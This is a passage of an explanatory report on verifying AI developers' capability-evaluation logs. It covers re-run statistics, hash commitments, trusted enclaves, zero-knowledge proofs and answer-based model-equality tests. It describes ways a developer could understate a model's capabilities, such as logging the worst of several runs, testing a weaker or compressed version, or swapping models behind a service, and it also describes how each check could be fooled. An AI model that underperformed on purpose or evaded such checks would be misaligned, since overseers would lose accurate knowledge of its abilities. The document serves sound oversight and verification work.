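The outsider would need at least nine solved tasks for a p-value below 0.05. The first model would solve at least nine in more than 99% of re-runs. This figure is the test's power, the chance that it detects a real difference. For the second model the power is zero, because it can never solve more than four tasks.

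Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that the usual error bars are too narrow when there are fewer than a few hundred tasks, which supports using special methods for test sets this small. Fisher's test is valid at any size but tends to be too cautious, so they recommend Bayesian methods instead. Their simplest one starts by treating every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely for each record, then updates on the results. In the first case, it gives a 99.99% probability that the re-run's underlying rate is higher. In the second, it gives 78%, which few people would consider enough to accuse a company of fraud.

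The p-value of 0.68 in the second case does not show that the developer tested honestly, either. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −8 to +19 percentage points, so the data are also compatible with a large deception. An outsider who wants to declare a match has to show that any gap is small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), which concerns changes in models' behaviour, does this by fixing in advance how large a difference would still count as no change. It also compares two samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero. An outsider could similarly do the exact re-run twice and see how far apart the two scores are.

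### Comparing task by task

Comparing only total scores ignores which tasks each run solved. In the second case, the re-run solved both tasks solved in the log and two more. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing results on each question and then averaging the differences. A question that is hard in one run is usually hard in the other, and this method cancels out that shared difficulty. By Miller's sample-size formula, an outsider would need roughly 430 tasks like these for an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 5% to 10% by comparing totals, but only about 150 by comparing task by task.

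That is still far more than 40. But the outsider made ten attempts at each task, and can use them all if it doesn't stop at the first success. Take one of the two tasks that the log records as unsolved and the re-run solved. The log implies ten failures. The outsider, with a 50% chance each time, would see about five successes in ten. If both sides had really made ten attempts under the same conditions, the 20 attempts would be interchangeable, and the chance that all five successes landed in the outsider's ten would be

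C(10, 5) / C(20, 5) = 252 / 15,504

or about one in 62. For this to happen on two of the four solvable tasks, the chance is below one in 600. The same re-run that gave a p-value of 0.68 on totals now gives strong evidence that the developer never made those ten attempts.

The example favours the method because a model with a 50% chance of solving a task is very unlikely to fail it ten times in a row. The method would work less well on tasks that the model seldom solves. The example still suggests that outsiders should record every attempt separately, and that a log with only "solved" or "not solved" for each task is harder to check.

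Fisher's test on totals is too weak here for another reason. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates two sources of chance. Data noise comes from which questions were in the test, and prediction noise comes from the model giving different answers to the same question. An outsider checking whether a log is true can ignore data noise, because the check concerns only the 40 tasks that both sides used. An outsider who wants to say what the model could do on other tasks of the same kind has to count both.

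Extra runs reduce only the prediction noise, but that is often the larger part of the noise. For HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that two typical models' total scores must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant. Comparing the models question by question and averaging over repeated runs lowers this to between 2 and 4 points. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) uses repeated runs to measure the share of total variation that comes from differences between tasks. In the 40-task example, this share is zero for the model with a 5% chance on every task and 0.47 for the model with four solvable tasks, so repeated runs would also tell the two models apart.

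### Luck in the original run

Even identical tests of the same model give different scores. Bjarnason and colleagues repeated each test ten times, for 60,000 trajectories in all. Within each group of ten runs, the highest and lowest scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

Setting the temperature to zero should remove the randomness, but the scores still varied, because small computer rounding differences can change which token is most probable. On one task, two runs at zero temperature were identical for 93 tokens. Then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first went straight to a specific file and eventually put its patch in the wrong place, while the second searched more widely and solved the task. An outsider therefore can't require an identical transcript as proof that a log is honest.

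The typical standard deviation in these tests was 1.5 points on 500 tasks. On 40 tasks with a similar mix of difficulty, it would be about 5 points, or two tasks, so an honest developer that logged six flags might easily have logged four or eight.

Repeating the re-run removes the luck on the outsider's side but can't remove the luck in the log. Miller's formula shows how much this matters. In an exact re-run the model has the same chance on each task both times, so the smallest gap in average score that the outsider can reliably detect is

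δ = 2.8 × √[σ² × (1/*K*₁ + 1/*K*₂) / *n*]

Here *n* is the number of tasks, *K*₁ and *K*₂ are the attempts per task in the log and in the re-run, and σ² is the variance of a single attempt, averaged over the tasks. The factor 2.8 corresponds to 80% power and a 5% risk of a false alarm. If the tasks' success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, σ² is 1/6. For 40 tasks, this gives the following.

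| Attempts per task in the log | Attempts per task in the re-run | Smallest detectable gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 26 |
| 1 | 10 | 19 |
| 1 | Unlimited | 18 |
| 10 | 10 | 8 |

These figures are slightly optimistic because they rely on the approximation that Bowyer and colleagues warn about. They still show that logging only one attempt per task limits what anyone can later prove about a developer's log, however much the outsider spends on re-runs. If a test has 40 tasks with one attempt each, an exact re-run is fairly unlikely to expose a ten-point lie about the score.

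A developer can also use this randomness without writing anything false. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) says that "One run is one draw" and warns against choosing the best run after seeing the results. A developer that wants a low score would choose the worst. The lowest of five runs is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, or about two and a half tasks out of 40. Someone who checked that one score would find a small gap and reasonably attribute it to chance.

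### Accusing an honest developer

An outsider who checks many logs will sometimes find a large gap where nobody did anything wrong. With a 5% false-alarm rate per test, checking 20 logs from honest developers will produce at least one false alarm 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰). Fisher's test would produce fewer because it is conservative, but the problem remains for anyone who accuses a developer on the basis of a single p-value.

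The usual correction is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so each of 20 tests would need a p-value below 0.0025. In the 40-task example, the outsider would then need 14 solved tasks instead of nine. The power against the model with an even 5% chance would fall from over 99% to about 80%, so about one such lie in five would go undetected. The correction protects honest developers but makes dishonest ones harder to catch. Extra tasks or attempts would avoid this trade-off, but they cost money.

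False alarms make up a larger share of flags when deception is rare. Suppose 2 in every 100 logs are false, and the check catches 80% of false logs and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. For every 100 logs, it flags an average of 1.6 false ones and 4.9 honest ones, so about three in four flags are mistaken. A flag should therefore lead to questions rather than a penalty.

A second re-run helps only if the first was unusually lucky. If the developer honestly logged an unusually unlucky run, every re-run will score higher. The way outsiders choose which logs to check can make this problem worse. The Frontier Model Forum says that replicators usually concentrate on results that are surprising, safety-critical or near a threshold. That is a good use of limited effort, but a surprisingly low score is more likely than most to come from an unlucky run, and so more likely to rise when the test is repeated.

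Re-running several entries from the same developer gives a better test. Luck should even out across honest logs, so exact re-runs should score higher about as often as lower, provided the outsider didn't select the entries for their low scores. If the logs were honest, the chance of ten re-runs all differing from them in the same direction would be two in 1,024, so ten higher scores would be suspicious even if no single gap were significant. This could expose a developer that always logs the worst of five runs. It wouldn't expose one that sets the budget too low every time and logs the results truthfully, because exact re-runs would match those logs.

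### A curve instead of a score

The log entry's 15% is the score at one budget. An outsider can learn more by noting how many tokens the model had used when it first solved each task, and then plotting the share of tasks solved against the tokens spent. McFadyen and colleagues built their curves this way. One long run gives the score at every smaller budget too, so a stronger re-run in the developer's own scaffold can double as an exact one. The curve should pass close to the logged score at 200,000 tokens, and the part beyond that shows what the budget cut off. (This works only if the scaffold doesn't tell the model how many tokens remain, because a model that knew its limit might pace itself differently.)

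A curve that is still rising at the stated budget is a warning that the budget, rather than the model's ability, determined the score. To decide whether a model is still improving, McFadyen and colleagues measure the slope over the last doubling of tokens:

*g* = [score at the cap − score at half the cap] / log₁₀ 2

Suppose the model in the invented entry had captured four flags by 100,000 tokens and six by 200,000. Its score would have risen from 10% to 15%, making *g* about 17 points per tenfold increase in tokens, far above their cut-off of one. If it kept gaining five points per doubling, it would reach the 40% threshold after five more doublings, at 6.4 million tokens, well below the 50 million that AISI allowed on its own capture-the-flag tasks.

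The curve's slope depends on two flags and the curve could level off straight away, so it isn't a forecast. But the words "full evaluation complete" would be hard to defend beside it. The developer could have drawn the curve from its own runs at no extra cost, and an outsider could draw it from the logged trajectories before deciding whether to pay for a re-run.

A curve over the number of attempts is useful for the same reason. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) traces its long-run shape to the tasks with success rates near zero. If the model has a tiny but real chance on many tasks, the score keeps creeping upwards as attempts accumulate. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) gives an approximation for large *k*:

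1 − pass@k ≈ *C* × *k*^(−α)

*C* is a constant, and α is smaller when more of the tasks have success rates very close to zero. Each doubling of attempts multiplies the unsolved share by 2^(−α). With α = 0.5, a model that leaves 60% of tasks unsolved would leave about 42% after twice as many attempts and 30% after four times as many. If a log reports only the first score, readers can't tell how easily more attempts would improve it.

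A flat curve is harder to interpret. On The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated network attack, McFadyen and colleagues found that the curves for both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos Preview levelled off. Sonnet 4.5 seemed to have reached the limit of its ability, while Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps. A curve can also go flat because the scaffold limits the number of turns or manages the model's memory badly. In that case, more tokens won't help, but a different scaffold might.

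The reason each failed run stopped can help separate these cases. When models received no feedback on their answers, 34.5% of TerminalBench runs ended because they ran out of tokens, compared with 7.9% of SWE-Bench Pro runs. Nearly all the SWE-Bench Pro runs ended because the model kept submitting the same answer. More tokens might have rescued some of the runs that used up their tokens. If the model keeps repeating itself, the outsider would do better to change the prompt or scaffold, or restart the run.

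## What must the developer record and keep for a re-run?

Every kind of re-run uses the developer's own model files, and the exact and equal-budget kinds also depend on its record of the settings. The outsider needs assurance that nobody has changed either since the test. A developer can provide this with a hash commitment, without handing over the files or the record straight away.

### How a fingerprint fixes a file

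The fingerprint in the invented log entry comes from a hash function. SHA-256, a common one, produces 256 bits from a file of any size, which people usually write as 64 characters. Even a one-bit change to the file gives a completely different result. A commitment takes four steps:

1. The developer picks a long random number *r* and computes *c* = H(*r*, *m*), where *m* is the file and H is the hash function.
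2. It gives *c* to an outside party, which notes the date. The developer keeps *m* and *r* to itself.
3. When an outsider comes to check the test, the developer hands over *m* and *r*.
4. The outsider repeats the calculation. If the result equals *c*, the file is the one the developer committed to.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), a design for verifiable AI testing, requires the hash function to be collision resistant and pre-image resistant. Collision resistance means that nobody can feasibly find two files with the same fingerprint, so the developer can't swap the file later. With SHA-256, finding such a pair by brute force would take about 2¹²⁸ tries. Pre-image resistance means that nobody can feasibly work back from a fingerprint to a file, so publishing *c* doesn't reveal the model.

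The random number *r* protects short files, whose contents people could guess. Without it, if the developer committed to a one-word record of whether its safety filters were on, anyone could compute the fingerprints of "on" and "off" and see which one matched. With *r* included, they would have to guess *r* too.

The developer can commit to many files at once by listing their fingerprints in a record and computing a fingerprint of that record. It can then show an outsider the scaffold without showing the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model.

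A fingerprint mismatch doesn't show how much a file has changed. Saving the same weights in a different format changes the fingerprint but not the model's behaviour, while quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits, may also change the score. Schnabl and colleagues' test model scored 51.4% on MMLU at four bits and 58.9% at 16, a difference they attribute to both precision and context size. The developer should therefore commit to the exact file it ran.

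The date matters as well, because a developer that commits to the model, tasks and budget only after seeing the scores can still pick the worst run. If it has to commit before each run, the outside party can ask about any plan that never produced a result. This wouldn't catch a run that the developer never registered.

### What has to stay fixed

| Item | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Model weights, version and precision | The outsider may test a different model, and the developer can blame any gap on later training |
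| System prompt (standing instructions to the model) | An instruction to be brief or cautious may have lowered the score, and nobody can tell by how much |
| Refusal training and safety filters, on or off | A refusal or a blocked answer looks like inability |
| Scaffold code | The outsider builds a different scaffold, and the scores are no longer comparable |
| Tools and software environment | An update may fix the flaw that a hacking task depends on, or break a tool |
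| Task set, including any tasks dropped | The developer may have removed tasks that the model solved |
| Grader: answer key, scoring code or grading model | The same answer may pass in one run and fail in the other |
| Sampling settings, such as temperature and reasoning mode | A setting that costs nothing to change may explain the whole gap |
| Number of attempts, with the result of each | The outsider may compare one try with ten, and can't compare the runs task by task |
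| Token and time limits | A run that hit the limit looks like one where the model had finished trying |
| Full transcripts | Nobody can separate refusals, crashes and cut-off runs from real failures |

Even the answer format can change whether one model scores higher than another. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) gives an example from the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks models to find the problems in laboratory protocols. OpenAI used a version with one correct choice per question, and both o3 and the earlier o1 scored 59%. SecureBio, which designed the test, later ran a harder version in which the model must pick out every correct choice, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%.

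This isn't evidence of bad faith, because OpenAI named the format in its report and SecureBio published its recommended method only afterwards. The easier format probably hid an improvement, but an outsider who didn't know the format might have compared 44% with 59% and concluded that OpenAI's result was too high.

### Stating a budget that someone can check

The record has to include the rule for counting tokens, because "200,000 tokens per attempt" in the invented log entry is ambiguous. In an agent loop, the model usually re-reads its history at every step. Suppose each step adds 1,000 tokens. If the developer counts only new tokens, the budget lasts 200 steps. If the developer also counts the re-read history, *n* steps use 1,000 × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens, and the budget covers only 19 steps.

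The developer also needs to record how many tokens were actually used, not just the cap. Runs with a cap of 50 million tokens may have used far fewer if the scaffold stopped each one after 20 steps. The outsider can recount the tokens from the transcripts and compare the total with the developer's figure.

How much a model can write within a time limit depends on the hardware. A model that writes 60 tokens per second can write at most 216,000 in an hour, while one that writes 10 per second can write only 36,000. A developer that sets a time limit should also record how many tokens per second the model wrote.

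The stopping rule and the feedback belong in the budget because they determine how much the model can do with its tokens. If the developer fine-tuned the model, it should record the training data and commit to the resulting file separately.

Staff hours are the hardest item to verify, because most of the work happens before the test and doesn't appear in its transcripts. An outsider could compare the claimed hours with dated drafts of the prompts and scaffold, and with the number of tokens used in trial runs.

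A full record of the invented test might look like this. The fingerprints are also invented, and shortened.

| Field | Record |
|---|---|
| Dates | Plan committed 3 March; test run 4 March; results committed 5 March |
| Model | Release candidate 4, 16-bit weights; 7c1e…b402 |
| Other versions at test time | Candidate 5; candidate 4 without refusal training. Neither tested |
| System prompt | Full text attached; 19fa…03dd |
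| Safeguards | Refusal training on; filters off; no attempt to get around refusals |
| Scaffold | Standard agent loop, no compaction; e580…61c7 |
| Tools and environment | Command line; no debugger or internet; software image a94b…2f10 |
| Tasks | 40 capture-the-flag exercises; 12 others dropped as broken before the run, list attached; 05d3…c8ee |
| Grader | Exact match with the flag; script b7f2…4a19 |
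| Sampling | Temperature 1.0; reasoning mode on |
| Cap per attempt | 200,000 tokens, counting re-read history; 2 hours at about 60 output tokens per second |
| Cap in total | 40 tasks × 1 attempt × 200,000 = 8 million tokens |
| Actual use | 4.97 million tokens; mean 124,250 per attempt; each attempt listed in an attachment |
| Stopping rule | First submission, refusal, model gives up, or either limit |
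| Feedback | None; one submission per attempt |
| How the runs ended | Correct flag 6; wrong flag or gave up 12; refusal 5; token limit 17; time limit 0 |
| Fine-tuning | None |
| Staff effort | 30 hours on prompts and scaffold; 4 hours reading transcripts; 1.2 million tokens on trial runs |
| Transcripts | All 40, complete; d21c…9b56 |
| Other runs of this test | None |
| Result | 6 of 40 (15%); 4 flags within the first 100,000 tokens |
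| Retention | All files until two years after the model's withdrawal; outside auditor holds the record's fingerprint |

The test is still weak, but readers can now see why. The token limit ended 17 runs and refusals ended five, so 22 of the 34 failures are poor evidence that the model couldn't do the task. Readers who saw only the total would have missed this, because the developer used only 62% of its allowance and seems to have had plenty left.

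### What developers report now

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes the closest published standard, with 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks. For full marks on elicitation, a developer must identify the model version and the active safeguards, and describe the prompts, tools, scaffold, fine-tuning data, sampling settings and resource limits. If some of this would help an attacker, the developer can show it to an independent third party, which then vouches for it publicly.

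STREAM would cover much of the sample record, but its elicitation criteria include ceilings and not actual use. They don't require total staff hours either, although a sample text gives them (six researchers for eight weeks). McCaslin and colleagues stress that STREAM measures the quality of the reporting, so a developer could get full marks for a perfect description of a weak test.

Software such as Inspect, an open-source program for running evaluations that UK AISI maintains, can record many of the settings automatically. According to UK AISI's *Log Files*, Inspect logs the model, settings and token use for every evaluation, and the input, output and score for each task. By default, it keeps raw model requests and replies only for the first few calls and for errors, so a developer that expects an exact re-run should turn on full recording.

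Operators can also change some limits while a test is running. UK AISI's technical reference *inspect_ai.log* describes how the log stores each change with its author and time, and how to work out the settings in force at the end. Users can also edit scores after the run. Inspect's editing function preserves the earlier score, but a user can instead alter the log directly and save it. The developer should therefore commit to the log as soon as the run ends.

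Published results contain far less than this. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric. They looked for the temperature and maximum number of tokens, plus the scaffold, evaluation plan and limits for tests of agents. At least one of these was missing in 96.5% of cases, and every agent result lacked both the plan and the limits. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both the developer and an outsider had reported, outsiders supplied 16.6% of the basic settings on average and developers supplied none.

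These figures may overstate the problem. They come from a database of public results, mostly on ordinary benchmarks, and a developer might keep a complete log privately but publish only a score. Settings can also get lost when results move between formats, because the main testing programs store them in incompatible ways. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) tries to solve this with a shared format.

Studies of developers' safety reports also found gaps. Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to the reports for o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed of spring 2025. None gave full details of elicitation. In *Audit Cards* (2025), Staufer, Yang and colleagues scored 20 reports by developers and outside testers from 0 to 2 on several features. Descriptions of the method averaged 1.15, but descriptions of the testers' access and resources averaged 0.35, with 13 reports scoring zero.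 Reed and colleagues thought reporting was improving, so it may be better now.

Academic papers also often omit test settings. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) checked the full text of papers on reasoning models and found that only 21.2% disclosed whether reasoning was turned on.

### What nobody can freeze

In a re-run, a model with web access may find a page that didn't exist during the original test, perhaps with the answer on it. The developer can save every page the model opened in the original test, but the model may look for other pages in the re-run. Using a fixed offline collection of pages avoids the problem but makes the test somewhat less realistic.

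Outside services can change or close. If the grader was another company's model and the company has withdrawn it, the outsider can first regrade the logged answers with the replacement. Any change in the logged score then comes from the grader, and the outsider can compare the new run with the regraded score.

Replacement hardware may round numbers differently, although this should matter less over many runs. It may also be unable to run the old file. The developer then has to convert the weights, which changes their fingerprint. Schnabl and colleagues quantise the weights inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that signs a statement linking the old fingerprint to the new one. Other conversions could use the same method.

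Tests with human participants, such as studies of how much a model helps people with a task, can't be re-run exactly. The original participants have already practised the task, and new ones may differ in skill or be more used to working with AI. The developer can keep the recruitment rules, instructions, session recordings and anonymised scores so that outsiders can reanalyse the data or run a similar study.

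### How long to keep the weights

A fingerprint is useless without the file it identifies. If a developer deleted the weights after a weak test, the log would still be authentic and nobody could refute it, so outsiders should count a missing file as a failed check.

Whatever the law requires, the developer needs to keep the file for as long as anyone relies on the result. This can be longer than the model is on sale, because a developer may argue that a new model is safe by comparing it with an old one. Staufer and colleagues recommend stating what would make an evaluation obsolete, such as substantial further fine-tuning. Those conditions could help set an end date, with an extra year or two for outsiders to finish their checks.

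Storing a model costs little. One with a trillion parameters at two bytes each takes up 2,000 gigabytes, so at two cents per gigabyte per month, one copy costs $40 a month. Theft is the greater concern, particularly of a version without refusal training. The developer could leave an encrypted copy with an outside party and keep the key. The evidence would then survive if the developer deleted its own copy, but not if it destroyed the key.

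The developer also has to keep the software that runs the weights and check now and then that it still works.

### The right file may not be the strongest one

If release candidate 4 matches its fingerprint, the outsider has the file named in the log. But the developer may have had a more capable version and chosen candidate 4 because it would score lower. All three kinds of re-run use the named file, so none would reveal that choice. A stronger re-run with fine-tuning might recover some of the missing capability, but the outsider wouldn't know that a more capable version had existed.

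McCaslin and colleagues warn that earlier versions of a model are often less capable than the final one. They ask developers to state whether they tested the version they released and, if not, to estimate the difference. If the developer also committed to the released file, an outsider could measure the difference by running some of the tasks on both versions. This wouldn't help with a model that the developer uses internally and never releases.

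Developers would have to test the model both with and without refusal training and use the higher score, because the version without refusal training can score lower. McCaslin and colleagues point out that OpenAI's o1 scored higher with its safeguards than without them on two chemical and biological tests, possibly because the training that removes refusals also damages ability.

A developer could also commit to every version it saves during training. Outsiders could then choose which ones to test, and an unexplained gap in the dates could suggest that a version is missing. But the developer could still leave out a fine-tuned variant, and the list would look complete.

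Goemans and colleagues argue that a low score needs separate evidence that the evaluation followed best practice. As part of that evidence, the developer could sign a statement that it had no stronger version to test at the time. The statement might be false, but a developer that deliberately tested a weaker version would have to lie to sign it.

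## How can outsiders test a model they are not allowed to hold?

Checking a model file against its fingerprint requires access to the file. Developers of closed models rarely give outsiders a copy, because anyone who got a leaked or stolen copy could run the model without its safeguards. Outsiders therefore usually have to re-run the tests on a machine someone else controls, and they need a way to tell whether that machine is running the committed model.

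| Route | Who could swap or weaken the model | What the outsider sees | Are large agent tests feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote access to the developer's service | The developer, at any time | Text replies | Yes |
| Work on the developer's premises | The developer, which still runs the machines | Whatever the agreement allows, perhaps including model internals | Yes, on the developer's hardware |
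| Trusted execution environment | The developer, by loading a different file (the fingerprint would expose this); anyone who can break the enclave | A signed score, or more if the test code outputs it | Probably, if the model fits on one server |
| Cryptographic proof | The developer, by committing to a different file | A score and a proof | No |
| Open weights | The developer, before release | Everything in the file | Yes, if the outsider can afford the hardware |

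### Remote access, visits and downloads

With remote access, the outsider runs the scaffold and the practice network on its own computers and sends prompts to the developer's service. The outsider could easily give the model in the invented log entry ten attempts at each task. But the developer could substitute an older or compressed model, or add a hidden instruction to be brief, and could make these changes for the outsider's account alone.

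A service can also weaken a model by accident. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, describe a bug at Anthropic that went undetected for weeks and kept the model from choosing its most likely tokens. The bug caused obvious syntax errors in code, so a hacking test run through the service at that time would probably have understated the model's ability.

An outsider can see much more on the developer's premises. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want auditors to have access to staff, model internals, training processes and records of computing use. A few auditors could see the most sensitive material on site under a strict non-disclosure agreement. Such access makes a swap harder to hide, but a developer that runs the server could still show the auditor one file and load another. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, of which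 only the highest would let auditors rule out significant deception. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible and place the best current practice at the lowest.

With open weights, an outsider can download the file, check its fingerprint and run any test it has the resources for. But these tests come too late to inform the decision to release the model, and the developer can't take it back if it proves dangerous. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) also point out in *Model Equality Testing* that most users have to rent access to Llama 3.1 405B because of its size. The company hosting it could substitute a different model.

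### A sealed computer between the two sides

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, lets two parties use the same computer without trusting each other or its owner. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory, so the machine's operator can't read or change what is inside. The processor also signs a statement of which software it loaded, called an attestation, with a key that is meant never to leave the chip.

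The Attestable Audits protocol, which Schnabl and colleagues designed, uses an enclave to run a test that the developer can't see on a model that the outsider can't see:

1. The outsider agrees the test code and data with a regulator.
2. The enclave starts from a published software image, creates a pair of keys, and signs an attestation covering the image and the public key.
3. The developer and the outsider check the attestation. The developer then encrypts the model for the enclave, and the outsider encrypts the test code and data.
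4. The enclave decrypts these files, computes their fingerprints and runs the test in a sandbox, so that nothing in the model or the test code can tamper with the process.
5. The test code outputs one overall score. The enclave signs a statement that binds the score to the fingerprints of the model, code and data, and publishes it in a transparency log.

In an optional last stage, users can talk to the model as it runs in an enclave and get a signature linking each reply to the audited file.

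The outsider still has to compare the fingerprint in the signed statement with the one the developer committed to earlier. Otherwise the developer could load a weaker model and get a valid signature for it. A single score also doesn't show refusals or cut-off runs, so an outsider who wants to explain a low score should write test code that reports those too.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on an Amazon enclave that had no GPU, the type of chip that normally runs large models. They ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks.

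| | Enclave, ordinary processor | Same number of processor cores, no enclave | GPU, no enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 4-bit | 4-bit | 16-bit |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on MMLU | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

The enclave run cost about 48 times as much per token as the GPU run. Most of the difference came from using an ordinary processor, which cost 22 times as much per token as the GPU even without an enclave. At 1.84 tokens per second, a million tokens take more than six days. A run using all 50 million tokens that AISI allowed on its hacking tasks would take about ten months.

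The loss of accuracy is a more serious problem for a capability test. Memory limits forced Schnabl and colleagues to compress the model, which partly explains the 7.5-point gap. (Formatting may also have contributed, since the enclave score rises to 57.4% without the answers that the grader couldn't parse.) The verified run was therefore a weaker test. Schnabl and colleagues disclosed this and were only trying to show that the protocol works. But a developer that wanted a low score could also test a compressed model, blame memory limits, and still get a signed result from the enclave.

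### Enclaves on newer chips

Schnabl and colleagues expected GPU enclaves to bring the overhead down to perhaps five times. The overhead measured since then is much lower. Chrapek and Copik (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, found that Nvidia's H100 lost 4 to 8% of its throughput in protected mode, and less with larger batches and inputs. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports similar results for the later H200.

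In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) tested a server with eight B200 chips, with protection on and off. With protection on, a model with 229 billion parameters lost about 1.5% of its throughput on four chips and 3% on eight. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a confidential computing company, but their figures are broadly in line with the academic ones.

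They got these results only after careful configuration, and standard software lost 30 to 40%. Much of the avoidable slowdown comes from the commands the processor sends to the GPU, each of which takes about 12 microseconds longer over an encrypted channel. In a synthetic test with 181 commands per step, protection made each step 2.4 times slower. Bundling the commands cut the slowdown to 4%.

Agent tests produce long transcripts, which these enclaves can handle well. With 32,000 input tokens, Asad and Grunseid found no measurable loss in their recommended setup, but a 14.5% loss when they divided the model among the chips differently.

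Memory is still a limit. Eight B200s together have about 1,460 gigabytes, while a model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each needs 2,000. The developer would have to compress such a model or spread it over several servers, and Asad and Grunseid didn't measure the overhead of using several servers.

Hacking tests also need a practice network, unlike Schnabl and colleagues' benchmarks. The outsider could keep the network and scaffold on its own machines and send each prompt to the model in the enclave, as in the protocol's last stage. It would then have full transcripts with every reply signed.

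All of this depends on the chip maker being trustworthy and on nobody breaking the enclave. Schnabl and colleagues cite several published attacks, and some attacks need physical access, which a developer has if it owns the machine. Repeating the test in enclaves from different vendors would make a false result harder to produce, but it would also make the model easier to steal, because a thief would need to break only one of the enclaves.

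Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, get around the memory limit by running the model on ordinary GPUs. The developer saves the intermediate results at several points between the model's layers and hands over their fingerprints. Later, the outsider picks some blocks of layers at random. An enclave recomputes each block from its saved input and checks the output against the saved one, allowing for rounding. If the developer falsified a share *f* of the blocks, the chance that *n* random checks catch at least one is about

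1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If a tenth of the blocks were false, an outsider making 30 checks would have a 96% chance of catching the developer. An outsider could also use the method to check whether a developer that claims to have fine-tuned a model for the test really used the data and settings in its log.

### Proof without trusted hardware

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that they did a calculation correctly without revealing its secret inputs. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applies this to model tests. The developer translates the model into a long list of arithmetic constraints. For each test question, it produces a proof that weights with the stated fingerprint give the stated answer. Anyone can check the proofs without seeing the weights or trusting a chip maker.

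A proof is quick to check but extremely slow to produce. For nanoGPT, a tiny language model with 250,000 parameters, one inference took 2,781 seconds to prove and 2.7 seconds to check. Each token a language model generates requires a separate proof.

Specialised proof systems can handle larger models. Karvonen and colleagues cite one that takes 803 seconds per token for a model with 13 billion parameters. At that rate, proving an agent run that wrote 200,000 tokens would take about five years, although many machines could share the work. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) estimates that such proofs take 1,000 to 10,000 times as much computation as running the model normally.

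South and colleagues suggest running the model at normal speed and proving its answers afterwards, if necessary only those that someone challenges. This could work for spot checks on short answers. Agent tests are harder because the score also depends on tools. Even for a simple coding benchmark, a developer that wanted to keep the code its model wrote private would have to prove both that the model produced every token and that the code ran correctly.

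### Why identical prompts give different answers

Outsiders can use far fewer resources by judging from a service's answers whether it is running the right model. If a model always gave the same answer to the same prompt, they could simply compare the text.

Fixing the seed, the number that determines a model's random choices, makes those choices repeatable. But answers can still differ because of rounding, as they did in Bjarnason and colleagues' runs at zero temperature. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that commercial services have the same problem.

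The effect of rounding depends on the order in which numbers are added. A computer that keeps four digits rounds 1,000 + 0.4 to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 changes nothing. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1,000.8 and rounds to 1,001. On a GPU, the order of addition can depend on how many prompts the server is processing together, so other people's use of the service can change which token scores highest. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one prompt at zero temperature gave 80 different answers.

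Engineers can make the order of addition the same for every batch, but this slows the model down. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab got 1,000 identical outputs from an 8-billion-parameter model with an overhead of about 61.5%, and the developers of SGLang, a program for running models, later reduced the overhead to about 34%. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that one request for repeatable output can cut the throughput of a whole batch by 56%. A developer could probably accept these slowdowns for an occasional safety test.

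The outsider would also need the same number and version of GPUs, because changing either can change the model's answers, as *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports.

Even if both runs produced identical text, that wouldn't prove which model wrote it, because the developer could have used the same substitute model in both.

### Telling models apart by their answers

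Gao and colleagues' test compares two collections of answers to the same prompts, one from a trusted copy of the model and one from the service. For any two answers to a prompt, it counts the positions at which they have the same token. If *S* is the average count, the distance between collections A and B is

MMD = *S*(A, A) + *S*(B, B) − 2 × *S*(A, B)

If both collections of answers came from the same model, answers should agree about as often between collections as within them, and the distance between the collections, called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), should be close to zero. To see how large a distance chance alone would produce, the outsider can shuffle the answers between the collections many times and recalculate the distance each time.

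With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against models that were compressed or had a hidden text watermark. A harder version that compared characters detected every swap between unrelated models but only about 75% of swaps between some members of the Llama family. A developer that substituted an earlier version of its own model might therefore have a fair chance of going undetected.

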